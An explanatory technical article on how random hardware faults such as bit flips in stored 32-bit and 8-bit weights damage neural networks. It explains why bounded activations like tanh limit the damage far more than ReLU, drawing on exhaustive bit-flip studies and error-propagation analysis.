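# Random faults in neural networks: how tanh and ReLU activations affect the loss of accuracy

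## What is a random fault, and what does it do to a stored weight?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets their values, which the computer then stores in memory and reads each time the network runs. Occasionally, a memory chip or processor stores or computes a number incorrectly. Such a hardware fault can change a weight by a hundred-millionth or make it 10^38 times larger. How much accuracy the network then loses depends in part on its activation function, a short formula that every neuron uses to produce its output. Engineers usually choose this function for other reasons, such as speed of training. Networks that use tanh, whose output stays between -1 and 1, often remain accurate after faults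 that ruin networks that use ReLU, whose output has no upper limit.

### Neurons and activation functions

A neuron takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b, the bias:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This sum y is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies its activation function to y and passes the result on to the next layer of neurons. Three such functions matter here:

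- ReLU(y) = max(0, y)
- tanh(y) = (e^y - e^-y) / (e^y + e^-y)
- sigmoid(y) = 1 / (1 + e^-y)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns zero for a negative input and returns a positive input unchanged, so 3 gives 3 and 3 million gives 3 million. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that gives 0 at 0, about 0.76 at 1 and about 0.995 at 3, and never exceeds 1. Sigmoid has the same shape but runs from 0 to 1. All three are non-linear, which is necessary because a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

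A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so one faulty weight is used to compute many pre-activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. Softmax commonly turns these scores into probabilities by taking e^s for each score s and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. A fault can therefore reduce accuracy only if it changes which class has the highest score.

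### Where faults come from

Background radiation is the classic cause of random faults. A memory cell can hold its bit as a small electric charge, which a passing particle can disturb. Engineers call this a single event upset. Memory is especially exposed because it stores little charge per cell and covers a lot of silicon, as Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) point out in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*. Engineers can also cause faults by lowering a chip's supply voltage. This saves energy because dynamic power varies with the square of the voltage, but below a certain point the share of failing memory cells rises exponentially. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) aims to make networks tolerate the resulting errors. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues,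 2026) adds heat, timing violations, ageing, and small differences between chips made by the same process to the list of causes.

Faults of this sort are often transient, meaning that the particle passes without damaging the circuit. Permanent faults are in the hardware itself. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces them to defects that factory testing misses, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some permanent defects are intermittent and show up only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads. Even a transient fault can have a lasting effect on a stored weight, because the wrong value stays in memory, and is used for every input, until something rewrites it.

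Many devices protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which repair an isolated flip. Small battery-powered accelerators often lack the energy or chip area for these codes, and the common ones fail when two bits in the same word are wrong. Stutz and colleagues calculate that at an error rate of 1% per bit, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of two or more errors. Big data centres encounter faults because they run so much hardware. Tyagi and colleagues cite six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 that Meta attributed to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no warning from the hardware. They also cite a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

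These faults are random, but an attacker who knows the network can choose to flip the most damaging bits, so robustness to random faults does not guarantee robustness to attack. The best-known attack technique, Rowhammer, flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing the neighbouring rows. Security research has still produced some of the most useful data on random faults. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped every bit of every weight in several small networks, one at a time. The fraction of flips that do harm in such a test is also the probability that a single random flip does harm.

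### How researchers imitate a fault

Waiting for cosmic rays to cause faults is slow, so researchers mostly inject faults in software. A fault model specifies what goes wrong and where, and three such models are common.

The first is a **bit flip in a weight**. *The Impact of Faults on DNNs* (Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical procedure: pick a random weight in a layer, invert a random one of its 32 bits, write the weight back, measure accuracy on the test images, and repeat many times.

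A **bit flip in an activation** corrupts a neuron's output before the next layer uses it. Stutz and colleagues inject these flips after each block of layers, because a chip may store activations in the same low-voltage memory as the weights. Each flip affects only the current input, but new flips can occur with every later input.

In a **stuck-at fault**, a bit, a wire or a whole output stays at 0 or 1 regardless of its correct value. The fault has no effect when the correct value matches the stuck one. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) lists stuck weights as a common failure of memristive hardware, which stores numbers as electrical resistance.

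### One flip in a 32-bit number

What a flip does to a weight depends on how the computer writes the number down. The usual format for trained weights is 32-bit floating point, which works like scientific notation in base 2. Oracle's *Numerical Computation Guide* (2015) gives the layout. Counting from 0 at the low end, bits 0 to 22 hold a fraction f, bits 23 to 30 an exponent e between 0 and 255, and bit 31 the sign s. For e from 1 to 254 the value is

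(-1)^s × 1.f × 2^(e - 127)

where 1.f means 1 plus the binary fraction.

Hong and colleagues use 0.15625 as their example, which is 1.25 × 2^-3. Its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping one bit at a time gives the following:

| Flipped bit | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest fraction bit | 0.156250015 |
| 15 | 16th fraction bit from the bottom | 0.15673828 |
| 22 | top fraction bit | 0.21875 |
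| 23 | lowest exponent bit, 0 to 1 | 0.3125 |
| 29 | second-highest exponent bit, 1 to 0 | about 8.5 × 10^-21 |
| 30 | top exponent bit, 0 to 1 | 1.25 × 2^125, about 5.3 × 10^37 |
| 31 | sign | -0.15625 |

(Hong and colleagues print 0.15625828 for the second row, apparently a slip.)

Six of these seven flips leave a plausible value for a weight. The seventh turns on the top exponent bit, which adds 128 to the exponent. This multiplies the weight by 2^128, making it dozens of orders of magnitude larger than anything else in the network.

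Bit 30 is off in nearly every trained weight, so a random flip there almost always turns it on. The bit is on only when the stored exponent is 128 or more, which means the weight has a magnitude of 2 or more, and most trained weights are much smaller. In LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that nearly all weights were between -0.6 and 0.6, and most were between -0.1 and 0.1. In the much larger image-segmentation networks of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, over 99.9% of parameters had a magnitude below 2.

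The next three exponent bits are much safer to flip because they are already 1 for any magnitude from about 0.00003 up to 2, and flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a number. The most common exponent in that LeNet5 stood for 2^-6. Flipping bit 29 turns it into 2^-70, which makes the weight effectively zero. A network can usually tolerate losing one weight of 0.02. Hong and colleagues looked at the flips that cut accuracy by more than a tenth in five networks, and every one of them went from 0 to 1.

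Flips in the lower exponent bits do less damage, but they can still cause errors. Changing bit 26 from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^8, so 0.005 becomes 1.28. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues saw a peak of errors from this bit in one layer, where 97% of the parameters had a 0 in that position.

If a weight's magnitude is at least 1 but less than 2, its stored exponent is 127, or 01111111. Turning on the top bit makes the exponent 255, a code that the format reserves for special values. A weight of exactly 1 or -1 becomes infinite, because its fraction is zero. Any other weight in this range becomes NaN, "not a number", the marker for undefined results such as 0/0. Any sum or product that contains a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads. Weights this large are rare, but the scale factors in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it, tend to be near 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa,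 Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) found that these were the most sensitive parameters in the networks they tested in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*. The same fault turns a weight of exactly zero into 2, a much smaller error.

### Fixed-point and 8-bit numbers

Many accelerators store weights as small integers instead, to save memory and energy. In the basic scheme that Stutz and colleagues describe, m bits cover a range from -q to q in equal steps of size q / (2^(m-1) - 1). With 8 bits and q = 1, the step is 1/127, and 0.15625 is stored as 20, the nearest whole number of steps. Flipping the lowest bit makes it 21, or about 0.165. Flipping the top bit, which counts for -128 in the usual signed format, makes it -108, or about -0.85. This is the largest change a single flip can cause, about half the range, and no flip can take the weight more than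 one step outside the range.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for each format. Flipping bit k of an integer adds or subtracts 2^k steps, while flipping bit j of a floating-point number's exponent (again counting from 0) multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j), which for j = 7 is the factor of 2^128 above. The paper's formula for the variance of the error in an 8-bit integer gives 21,845 × p(1 - p) squared steps, where p is the chance that any one bit flips. A single random flip therefore moves the weight by a root-mean-square distance of about 52 steps out of 255.

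One exception is a fault in the scale factor. Practical 8-bit schemes often recover the real weight as S(q - Z), where q now stands for the stored integer, Z is an integer offset, and S is a scale factor that a whole layer may share. S is usually a floating-point number, so a flip of its top exponent bit rescales every weight that shares it. Such a flip is unlikely, however. In a layer of 25,000 8-bit weights with a 32-bit S and an 8-bit Z, only 0.02% of the stored bits belong to S or Z. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues left S and Z out of their injections for a similar reason.

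### Counting faults and measuring damage

The bit error rate p is the probability that any one stored bit flips, independently of the others. A network with W weights of m bits each therefore has p × m × W flips on average. Hong and colleagues' LeNet5 has 61,706 parameters, so at p = 10^-5 about 20 bits flip on average. Only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, and there is about a 46% chance that at least one top exponent bit flips. In VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, an average of nearly 1,400 top exponent bits flip at the same rate. So a p that is a mild test for LeNet5 is a hopeless one for VGG16, at least in floating point.

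Debnath and colleagues define the fault rate per number rather than per bit. Each weight or activation has a given probability of being hit, and a hit flips exactly one of its bits. For 8-bit numbers, a 1% rate by this definition flips an average of 0.125% of the bits.

Assuming that bits flip independently is convenient, but Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that it suits isolated memory upsets better than broken hardware. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from one chip whose errors look random and another whose errors line up in columns. The assumption fits defective processors even less well. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent stuck-at faults inside a data-centre graphics processor. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, and only about 1% were infinity or NaN. Of the remaining corruptions, fewer than 40% had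 just one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. These results suggest that uniform random flips exaggerate how often a defective processor produces enormous numbers, although it may still produce them. One of the example faults in Tyagi and colleagues' simulations, in a processor's cache, corrupted a whole row of values, mainly in the high-order bits.

Damage has several yardsticks too. The simplest is the accuracy that remains, or its complement, the test error after injection. Hong and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop:

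(accuracy before - accuracy after) / accuracy before

A ten-class network whose accuracy falls from 99% to 10%, the level expected from guessing, has a drop of 0.90. They call a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits, alone, causes a drop above 0.1. This makes vulnerable parameters easy to count, but a parameter that can remove 11% of the accuracy counts the same as one that can reduce the network to guessing. For segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues report the share of pixels whose label changes. They compare against the fault-free network's output rather than the correct labels, so a flip that corrects a pixel also counts as an error.

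The mean can mislead with any of these measures. Most random flips in a 32-bit weight do almost nothing and a few are ruinous, so almost no run has a loss near the mean. The mean also depends on which bits can be flipped. When Malekzadeh and colleagues compared sigmoid with ReLU, they injected faults only into the exponent bits of the sigmoid network, which raises the chance that a flip hits the top exponent bit from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

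## How does the same error pass through ReLU and through tanh?

If a fault changes a weight from w to w + δ, its neuron's pre-activation changes from y to y + ξ, where the error ξ is δx and x is the input that the weight multiplies. If several weights in the same neuron are faulty, their errors add up to a single ξ. How much of ξ reaches the next layer depends on the activation function.

### The output error for a given ξ

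For ReLU, the output error ReLU(y + ξ) - ReLU(y) has four cases:

- If y > 0 and ξ > -y, the output error is ξ.
- If y > 0 and ξ ≤ -y, the output error is -y.
- If y ≤ 0 and ξ > -y, the output error is ξ + y, which is ξ minus the distance from y up to zero.
- If y ≤ 0 and ξ ≤ -y, the output error is zero.

ReLU passes on all or nearly all of a large positive error, but a negative error, however large, can at most reduce the neuron's output to zero.

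The output of tanh lies between -1 and 1 with or without the fault, so the two outputs always differ by less than 2. More exactly, a positive error ξ in the pre-activation y can raise the output by at most 1 - tanh(y), and a negative one can lower it by at most 1 + tanh(y). Tanh also never enlarges an error, because its slope is 1 - tanh²(y), which is at most 1. For sigmoid, the output error is always less than 1 and at most a quarter of the size of ξ. The extreme case is a step function, which outputs 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 otherwise, so its output error is either 0 or 1.

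Here are the output errors for a neuron whose correct pre-activation is 0.5:

| Error ξ | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.075 | +0.023 | 0 |
| +3 | +3 | +0.54 | +0.35 | 0 |
| -3 | -0.5 | -1.45 | -0.55 | -1 |
| +10^37 | +10^37 | +0.54 | +0.38 | 0 |
| -10^37 | -0.5 | -1.46 | -0.62 | -1 |

ReLU has the smallest error of the four in both negative rows. It is dangerous only when ξ is large and positive, because its error then has no upper bound.

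### Average error over random faults

Since faults are random, it helps to average over the possible values of ξ. Bacellar and colleagues do this for the square of the output error. If ξ has probability density f(ξ) and y > 0, the expected squared error for ReLU is

E[(Δa)²] = ∫ ξ² f(ξ) dξ (for ξ from -y to ∞) + y² × P(ξ ≤ -y)

where Δa is the output error. The second term can't exceed y². The first has no ceiling, so very rare events can dominate it: a one-in-a-million chance of ξ = 10^37 contributes 10^68. The paper calls the case y ≤ 0 symmetric, which isn't quite right. Negative errors then disappear completely, and the expected squared error is the integral of (ξ + y)² f(ξ) from -y upwards. It is still unbounded.

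For tanh the expected squared error is never more than E[ξ²] and always less than 4, whatever the distribution of ξ.

To get from a smooth curve to the step function, Bacellar and colleagues add a temperature τ to sigmoid:

σ_τ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x/τ))

As τ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step and the expected squared error approaches

P(sign(y + ξ) ≠ sign(y))

The result no longer depends on the size of ξ, only on whether the sign changes. As τ grows, the middle of the curve flattens into the line 1/2 + x/(4τ), and the expected squared error is about E[ξ²] / (16τ²). The paper ranks the step function as the most resilient to large errors, followed by tanh and ordinary sigmoid, then high-temperature sigmoid, with ReLU last. At any fixed temperature, the high-temperature sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, and an error of 10^37 would saturate it. The paper calls it unbounded, but this is true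 only of the approximating line.

The step function's first place also depends on the size of the error. It does best when the error is moderate and the pre-activation is well away from zero. If y = 2 and ξ = -1.5, the step output doesn't change, while sigmoid falls by 0.26 and ReLU by 1.5. Sigmoid does better when errors are huge and equally likely to be positive or negative, with a mean squared error of about 0.26 for the neuron in the table, against 0.5 for the step. If y is only 0.01, an error of -0.02 drops the step output from 1 to 0 but changes tanh by just 0.02. The order among the bounded functions is therefore much less reliable than the split between bounded and unbounded ones.

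### One spiked weight, followed into the next layer

The weight 0.15625 from the earlier example becomes 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5.3 × 10^37, when its top exponent bit flips. If its input is 0.5 and the neuron's other inputs contribute 0.3, the correct pre-activation is 0.3 + 0.078 = 0.378, and the faulty one is about 2.7 × 10^37.

Now suppose this neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, A with a weight of 0.1 and B with a weight of -0.1, and the rest of its layer contributes 0.4 to each.

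| | ReLU, correct | ReLU, faulty | tanh, correct | tanh, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the faulty neuron | 0.378 | 2.7 × 10^37 | 0.361 | 1 |
| Pre-activation of A | 0.438 | 2.7 × 10^36 | 0.436 | 0.5 |
| Output of A | 0.438 | 2.7 × 10^36 | 0.410 | 0.462 |
| Pre-activation of B | 0.362 | -2.7 × 10^36 | 0.364 | 0.3 |
| Output of B | 0.362 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.291 |

In the ReLU network, the total of 0.4 that A receives from its healthy inputs is lost, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits and adding 0.4 to 2.7 × 10^36 doesn't change it. B outputs zero. Every neuron in the layer now outputs either an enormous value or zero, depending on the sign of its weight on the faulty input, and the same thing happens in the next layer.

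This also explains why one fault can reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance. For any positive s, ReLU(s × v) = s × ReLU(v), so if the spike doubles, everything that depends on it doubles. In a fully connected network, the class scores become a fixed set of numbers multiplied by the size of the spike. A different image may change that size but not which score is highest, so the network gives the same label to every image that sends a positive signal through the faulty weight.

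In the tanh network, A and B are each off by less than 0.06. The faulty neuron outputs 1, which is wrong but of ordinary size, and the healthy inputs still affect the result. If the input to the spiked weight is negative, the neuron outputs -1 instead, so its output is in effect just the sign of that one input. The fault can change the next layer's pre-activations by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The damage is wider in a convolutional layer, because the same weight is applied across the whole image and an entire channel of outputs may saturate.

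Bounding an activation's output helps most when the next step is an exponential. Real NVP, a model that learns what normal data look like by passing them through a chain of reversible steps, multiplies its values by e^s, where s is the output of a small network. An error of 100 in s would multiply a value by about 10^43, more than a 32-bit number can hold. If tanh is applied to s, the factor stays between 0.37 and 2.72. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) tested such a model for detecting anomalies in satellites and found that tanh was the most robust of the activation functions it compared in the scale layers, which compute s.

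### How many failed neurons can a network tolerate?

A neuron with a spiked weight resembles what computer scientists call a Byzantine component, one that may send any value. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treat a neural network as a distributed system of such components. They assume that the healthy network approximates a target function to within ε' and that its user can accept a larger error, ε. Failures can therefore add an error of up to ε - ε'.

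Their first result is that if a neuron can transmit values of any size, no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron, because a neuron in the last hidden layer can always send a value large enough to push the output out of range. ReLU comes close to this case, since its only upper limit is the largest number the hardware can represent.

With bounded outputs, the network can survive some failures. Consider one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and a linear output, and suppose that some neurons crash, meaning that they output zero. Each crash removes at most w_m, the largest outgoing weight, so the network tolerates

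N_fail ≤ (ε - ε') / w_m

crashed neurons. With a budget of 0.08 and a largest weight of 0.01, that is eight.

In deeper networks the error also has to pass through healthy layers. If f neurons fail in layer l of L, and the others work, the bound on the output error is

C × f × w_(L+1) × the product of (K × N_i × w_i) over the layers i from l + 1 to L

Here N_i is the number of neurons in layer i, w_i is the largest weight into that layer, w_(L+1) is the largest weight into the output, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1/4 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh. C is the largest value a failed neuron can transmit. For tanh, setting C to 2 is safer, since a neuron may send -1 instead of 1.

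The bound is a worst case, and with tanh it can easily be useless. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons, no weight exceeds 0.1, and one neuron in the first layer fails. Each later layer multiplies the bound by K × 100 × 0.1, which is 10 for tanh and 2.5 for sigmoid. With tanh, the bound on the output error is 20, but the network's output can only range from -10 to 10, so the error could never exceed 20 anyway. With sigmoid, the bound is 0.625, and the network's output can vary by at most 10.

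In a follow-up, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) replaced the largest weights with average ones and extended the analysis to ReLU. They also crashed neurons in random networks with four layers of four neurons, while varying the slope K. With ReLU, the output error grew as K⁴, as the formula predicts. With sigmoid, it followed the formula only while K was well below 1, and then levelled off. The crashes only silenced neurons and produced no spike for ReLU to pass on, so saturation limited the growth of ordinary errors too.

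### What ReLU removes

When a hidden layer's inputs come from ReLU, they are all zero or positive, so a spike has the same sign as the faulty weight. A large negative weight can at most reduce its neuron's output to zero. Since roughly half the weights are negative, ReLU makes about half of the possible spikes fairly harmless.

Hong and colleagues confirmed this by replacing ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. In a small digit-reading network, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. In LeNet5, however, negative weights in the first layer were vulnerable even with ReLU. They suggest that changing these weights is much like corrupting the image. Another possible reason is that programmers often rescale images so that dark pixels become negative, and a huge negative weight times a negative pixel is a huge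 positive number.

ReLU's zeros also protect against faults in the next layer. A weight that a fault has raised to 5.3 × 10^37 contributes nothing when its input is exactly zero, so it affects only the images that activate the neuron before it. Tanh outputs are almost never exactly zero, so in a tanh network such a weight contributes for nearly every image. ReLU's protection depends on how often the input is zero. If the input is non-zero for 30% of images, the network can still misclassify most of that 30%.

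When many weights have modest errors, as in an 8-bit network, the benefit is less clear. Bacellar and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a pre-activation grows with the number k of non-zero inputs as

k × Var(Δw) + k² × (E[Δw])²

where Δw is the error in one weight. They conclude that sparse activations, such as those ReLU produces, suppress errors naturally. The second term, which comes from errors that lean in one direction, looks alarming because of the k². But at low fault rates it hardly matters. For a neuron with 128 active inputs, 8-bit weights of around 30 steps and p = 0.001, their formula for integers makes it thousands of times smaller than the first.

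The first term depends on the size of the inputs as well as their number. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, half of ReLU's outputs are zero, but the mean square of all its outputs is 0.5. For tanh it is about 0.39, because saturation shrinks the large values. With equal weight errors, the tanh layer would therefore pass on slightly less noise, even though it has no zeros. ReLU has an advantage here only if its outputs are much sparser or smaller than in this example.

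### Small errors and depth

Tanh gives little protection against small errors near zero, where its slope is close to 1. If y = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the output error is 0.049, or 98% of ξ. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) likewise describes a whole tanh network with small pre-activations as nearly linear. At y = 2, the slope is only 0.07, so tanh removes most of a small error.

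Sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, shrinks the signal along with the error. Because tanh(x) = 2 × sigmoid(2x) - 1, a sigmoid network can compute exactly the same function as any tanh network, but its weights between hidden layers have to be four times as large, which cancels the factor of 1/4. Sigmoid therefore has an advantage against errors of a given size only if training doesn't enlarge the weights to compensate.

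What happens to small errors over many layers depends on the gain g, the factor by which a layer multiplies the error it receives. The gain combines the slope of the activation function with the weights. Suppose that each layer also adds fresh errors with a mean square of v. Bacellar and colleagues then write the mean squared error after layer l as

e_l² = g² × e_(l-1)² + v

Starting from an error-free input, L layers give

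e_L² = v × (1 - g^(2L)) / (1 - g²)

If g is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at v / (1 - g²). If g is exactly 1, the fraction is undefined, but the recursion simply adds v at every layer and gives L × v. If g is above 1, the total grows exponentially. With v = 0.01:

| Gain g | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
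| 1.5 | 0.45 | 27 | about 88,000 |

The last two entries in the bottom row can occur with ReLU but not with tanh, whose squared output error is always below 4. A tanh network with a gain above 1 still amplifies small errors until saturation stops their growth. By then the output may be almost unrelated to the correct one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues saw the change of regime in their random networks, though they varied the slope K rather than the full gain. A crash further from the output did less damage when K was below 1 and more when K was above 1.

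Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculate the gain for very wide networks with random weights. If each weight has variance σ²/N, where N is the number of inputs to a neuron, the squared gain is

χ₁ = σ² × the mean of (slope of the activation function)²

with the mean taken over normally distributed pre-activations. ReLU has a slope of 1 for half of these and 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = σ²/2. For tanh it is close to σ² when pre-activations are small, and it falls as they grow and the neurons saturate. With the same small weights, then, a tanh layer passes on up to twice as much squared error as a ReLU layer. In practice, programmers usually start ReLU networks with larger weights, which removes much of this difference.

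A gain well below 1 damps errors but can make a deep network hard to train. The same χ₁ also multiplies the squared gradients, the signals that travel backwards through the network during training to adjust its weights, so they vanish if χ₁ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. Schoenholz and colleagues found that deep networks train only when χ₁ is close enough to 1 for their depth. At χ₁ = 0.8, for example, the squared difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e about every 4.5 layers, and a network much deeper than that would be hard to train. Their theory covers networks before training, and training may change the gain, but it suggests that a deep plain network can't start out strongly damped and still learn.

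A low gain wouldn't protect a ReLU network from a spike. At g = 0.5, an error of 10^37 would need about 123 layers to shrink to 1, while a single tanh would be enough.

### Errors that a bounded activation cannot stop

A fault can make a value so large that it overflows to infinity. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so a weight of 5.3 × 10^37 gives an infinite product whenever its input exceeds 6.4. Tanh maps positive infinity to 1, but ReLU passes it to the next layer, where infinity minus infinity, or infinity times zero, gives NaN.

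NaN passes through tanh and sigmoid unchanged, but with ReLU the result depends on the software. In *ReLU turns nan into zeros*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user found that ReLU returned 0 for NaN while sigmoid returned NaN. According to a later reply, newer versions return NaN for ReLU as well. The older behaviour can still occur in code that computes ReLU as the maximum of x and 0 with a standard graphics-card function. According to NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf* documentation, that function treats NaN as missing data and returns the other number, here 0. In such a program, ReLU removes NaN and tanh passes it on, which is the reverse of how they usually treat errors.

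NaN accounts for most of the serious errors left in bounded networks. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared three versions of an image-segmentation network, with ReLU, sigmoid, and hard sigmoid, which replaces the S-curve with three straight lines. They flipped the top exponent bit of parameters throughout each network and compared the mean error rate with the share of parameters between 1 and 2 in magnitude, nearly all of which turn into NaN. (The shares are high for trained weights, apparently because small batch-normalisation layers count as much as large layers in the average.)

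| Network | Mean error rate, top exponent bit | Share of parameters between 1 and 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 35.5% | 8.1% | 27.3 points |
| Sigmoid | 17.9% | 14.5% | 3.4 points |
| Hard sigmoid | 15.0% | 11.4% | 3.6 points |

If every NaN ruins the whole image, the last column shows roughly the damage from finite spikes. The bounded functions don't help with NaNs, but on that assumption they remove almost 90% of the damage from finite spikes, which strongly supports the mechanism above.

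A bounded activation also can't limit the error from a fault that occurs after it. The last layer computes the class scores with no tanh or ReLU after it, so a spike there directly changes the scores being compared. Hong and colleagues found that negative weights in this layer were vulnerable too, because softmax doesn't set negative values to zero. Replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, left the layer vulnerable.

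Faults in the last layer's biases have especially simple effects because no input multiplies these biases. If a positive bias becomes enormous, the network assigns its class to every pixel, and if a negative one does, the network never chooses its class. From the signs of the six biases and the frequency of each class, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues predicted that flipping the top exponent bit of a random bias would change 37% of pixels in the ReLU network, 67% in the sigmoid network and 52% in the hard-sigmoid network. The measured rates were 34%, 70% and 53%. The ReLU network did best because of the signs of its biases, which have little to do with ReLU's shape. It happened to have three positive biases, against five in the sigmoid network and four in the hard-sigmoid one, and forcing a class onto every pixel usually causes more errors than removing it.

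## How many single bit flips can ruin a tanh network, and how many a ReLU network?

In 2019, Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of a small image classifier, one at a time. Half of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip could seriously damage the network when it used ReLU, compared with only one parameter in 43 when it used tanh. Newer studies have mostly sampled bits instead, because testing every bit of a large network takes years of computing time.

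### An exhaustive count

The network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. It has four layers, with an activation function after each of the first three:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| Second convolutional layer | 5,000 | 20 | 5,020 |
| First fully connected layer | 16,000 | 50 | 16,050 |
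| Last fully connected layer | 500 | 10 | 510 |
| Whole network | 21,750 | 90 | 21,840 |

At 32 bits per parameter, there are 698,880 possible single-bit flips. Hong and colleagues tried each one and measured the network's accuracy on 10,000 images. Hong (2020) explains in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that they counted only accuracy drops of more than a tenth because earlier researchers had struggled to cause a drop that large.

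They repeated the count with different activation functions. They trained most versions from scratch, but made one by replacing ReLU with ReLU6 in a trained network, without further training.

| Activation function | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 95.71% or 98.13% | 10,972 | 50.2% |
| PReLU | 98.13% | 21,663 | 99.2% |
| tanh | 97.25% | 507 | 2.3% |
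| ReLU6, trained from scratch | 98.16% | 313 | 1.4% |
| ReLU6, swapped in after training | 95.71% | 542 | 2.5% |

The main table in the paper gives the ReLU network's accuracy as 95.71%, as do Hong and colleagues' conference slides, but the paper's table comparing activation functions gives 98.13%. The 98.13% is probably a copying error, since it is also the accuracy listed for the PReLU network. The version with ReLU6 swapped in scored exactly 95.71%, which makes sense if the original network did too and its activations rarely exceeded 6.

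The contradiction doesn't affect the vulnerability counts, but it makes this experiment poor evidence on whether tanh lowers accuracy. The tanh network is 1.5 points more accurate than the ReLU network if the ReLU figure is 95.71%, but 0.9 points less accurate if that figure is 98.13%.

Most single flips are harmless even with ReLU. Hong and colleagues found 11,019 harmful flips in the ReLU network's 10,972 vulnerable parameters, so nearly every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit. A random flip in the ReLU network therefore had about a 1 in 63 chance of doing serious damage. If each vulnerable parameter in the tanh network also had one harmful bit, the chance there was about 1 in 1,400.

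The count for ReLU stays high even when only larger accuracy drops are included. In LeNet5, another digit-reading network with ReLU, 46.8% of parameters could cause a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%, and about 40% could cause a drop of more than 50%.

### Why ReLU's share is about half

Only about half of the ReLU network's parameters are vulnerable, because ReLU removes the spikes that come from negative weights. The PReLU network is the same except for three extra parameters, the learned slopes for negative inputs. It lets those spikes through, and nearly all its parameters are vulnerable.

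Together, the four networks trained from scratch separate the effect of the bound from the effect of removing negative values:

| | No upper limit | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative inputs give zero | ReLU, 50.2% | ReLU6, 1.4% |
| Negative inputs give negative outputs | PReLU, 99.2% | tanh, 2.3% |

Adding an upper limit to ReLU removed 97% of the vulnerable parameters. Tanh lets negative values through, as PReLU does, yet its share of vulnerable parameters is less than a fortieth of PReLU's. The bound clearly matters most. Hong and colleagues give only one count for each version, so chance differences in training could partly explain the gap between capped ReLU (313) and tanh (507), but the gap between tanh and plain ReLU (10,972) is much too large to be due to chance.

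Tanh is unlikely to have helped by making the weights smaller during training, because a single bit flip can make even a small weight huge. Turning on the top exponent bit of 0.001 gives about 3.4 × 10^35, which is enough to swamp a ReLU network. Hong and colleagues expected smaller weights to help, so they tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation. Both made the weights smaller, but the share of vulnerable parameters in the digit network stayed between 49% and 51%. Doubling the width of the layers also left it at 50%.

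They tested 19 networks in all, on three sets of images. The share was between 40% and 51% for every network except the PReLU one. InceptionV3, an image classifier, had one of the lowest shares, 40.8%, because some of its parameters belong to auxiliary classifiers that do nothing after training. Without those parameters, its share was 46.5%.

Storing the weights in 8 bits had as large an effect as bounding the activations. An 8-bit version of LeNet5 had no vulnerable parameters, which would be expected if the damage comes from spikes, because an 8-bit weight can't hold a value that large.

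### Where are the tanh network's 507 weak points?

The tanh network had 507 vulnerable parameters, close to the 510 parameters in its last layer. This suggests that almost all of them come after the last tanh, where no activation function can limit an extreme value. This is an inference, because Hong and colleagues don't break down the 507 by layer.

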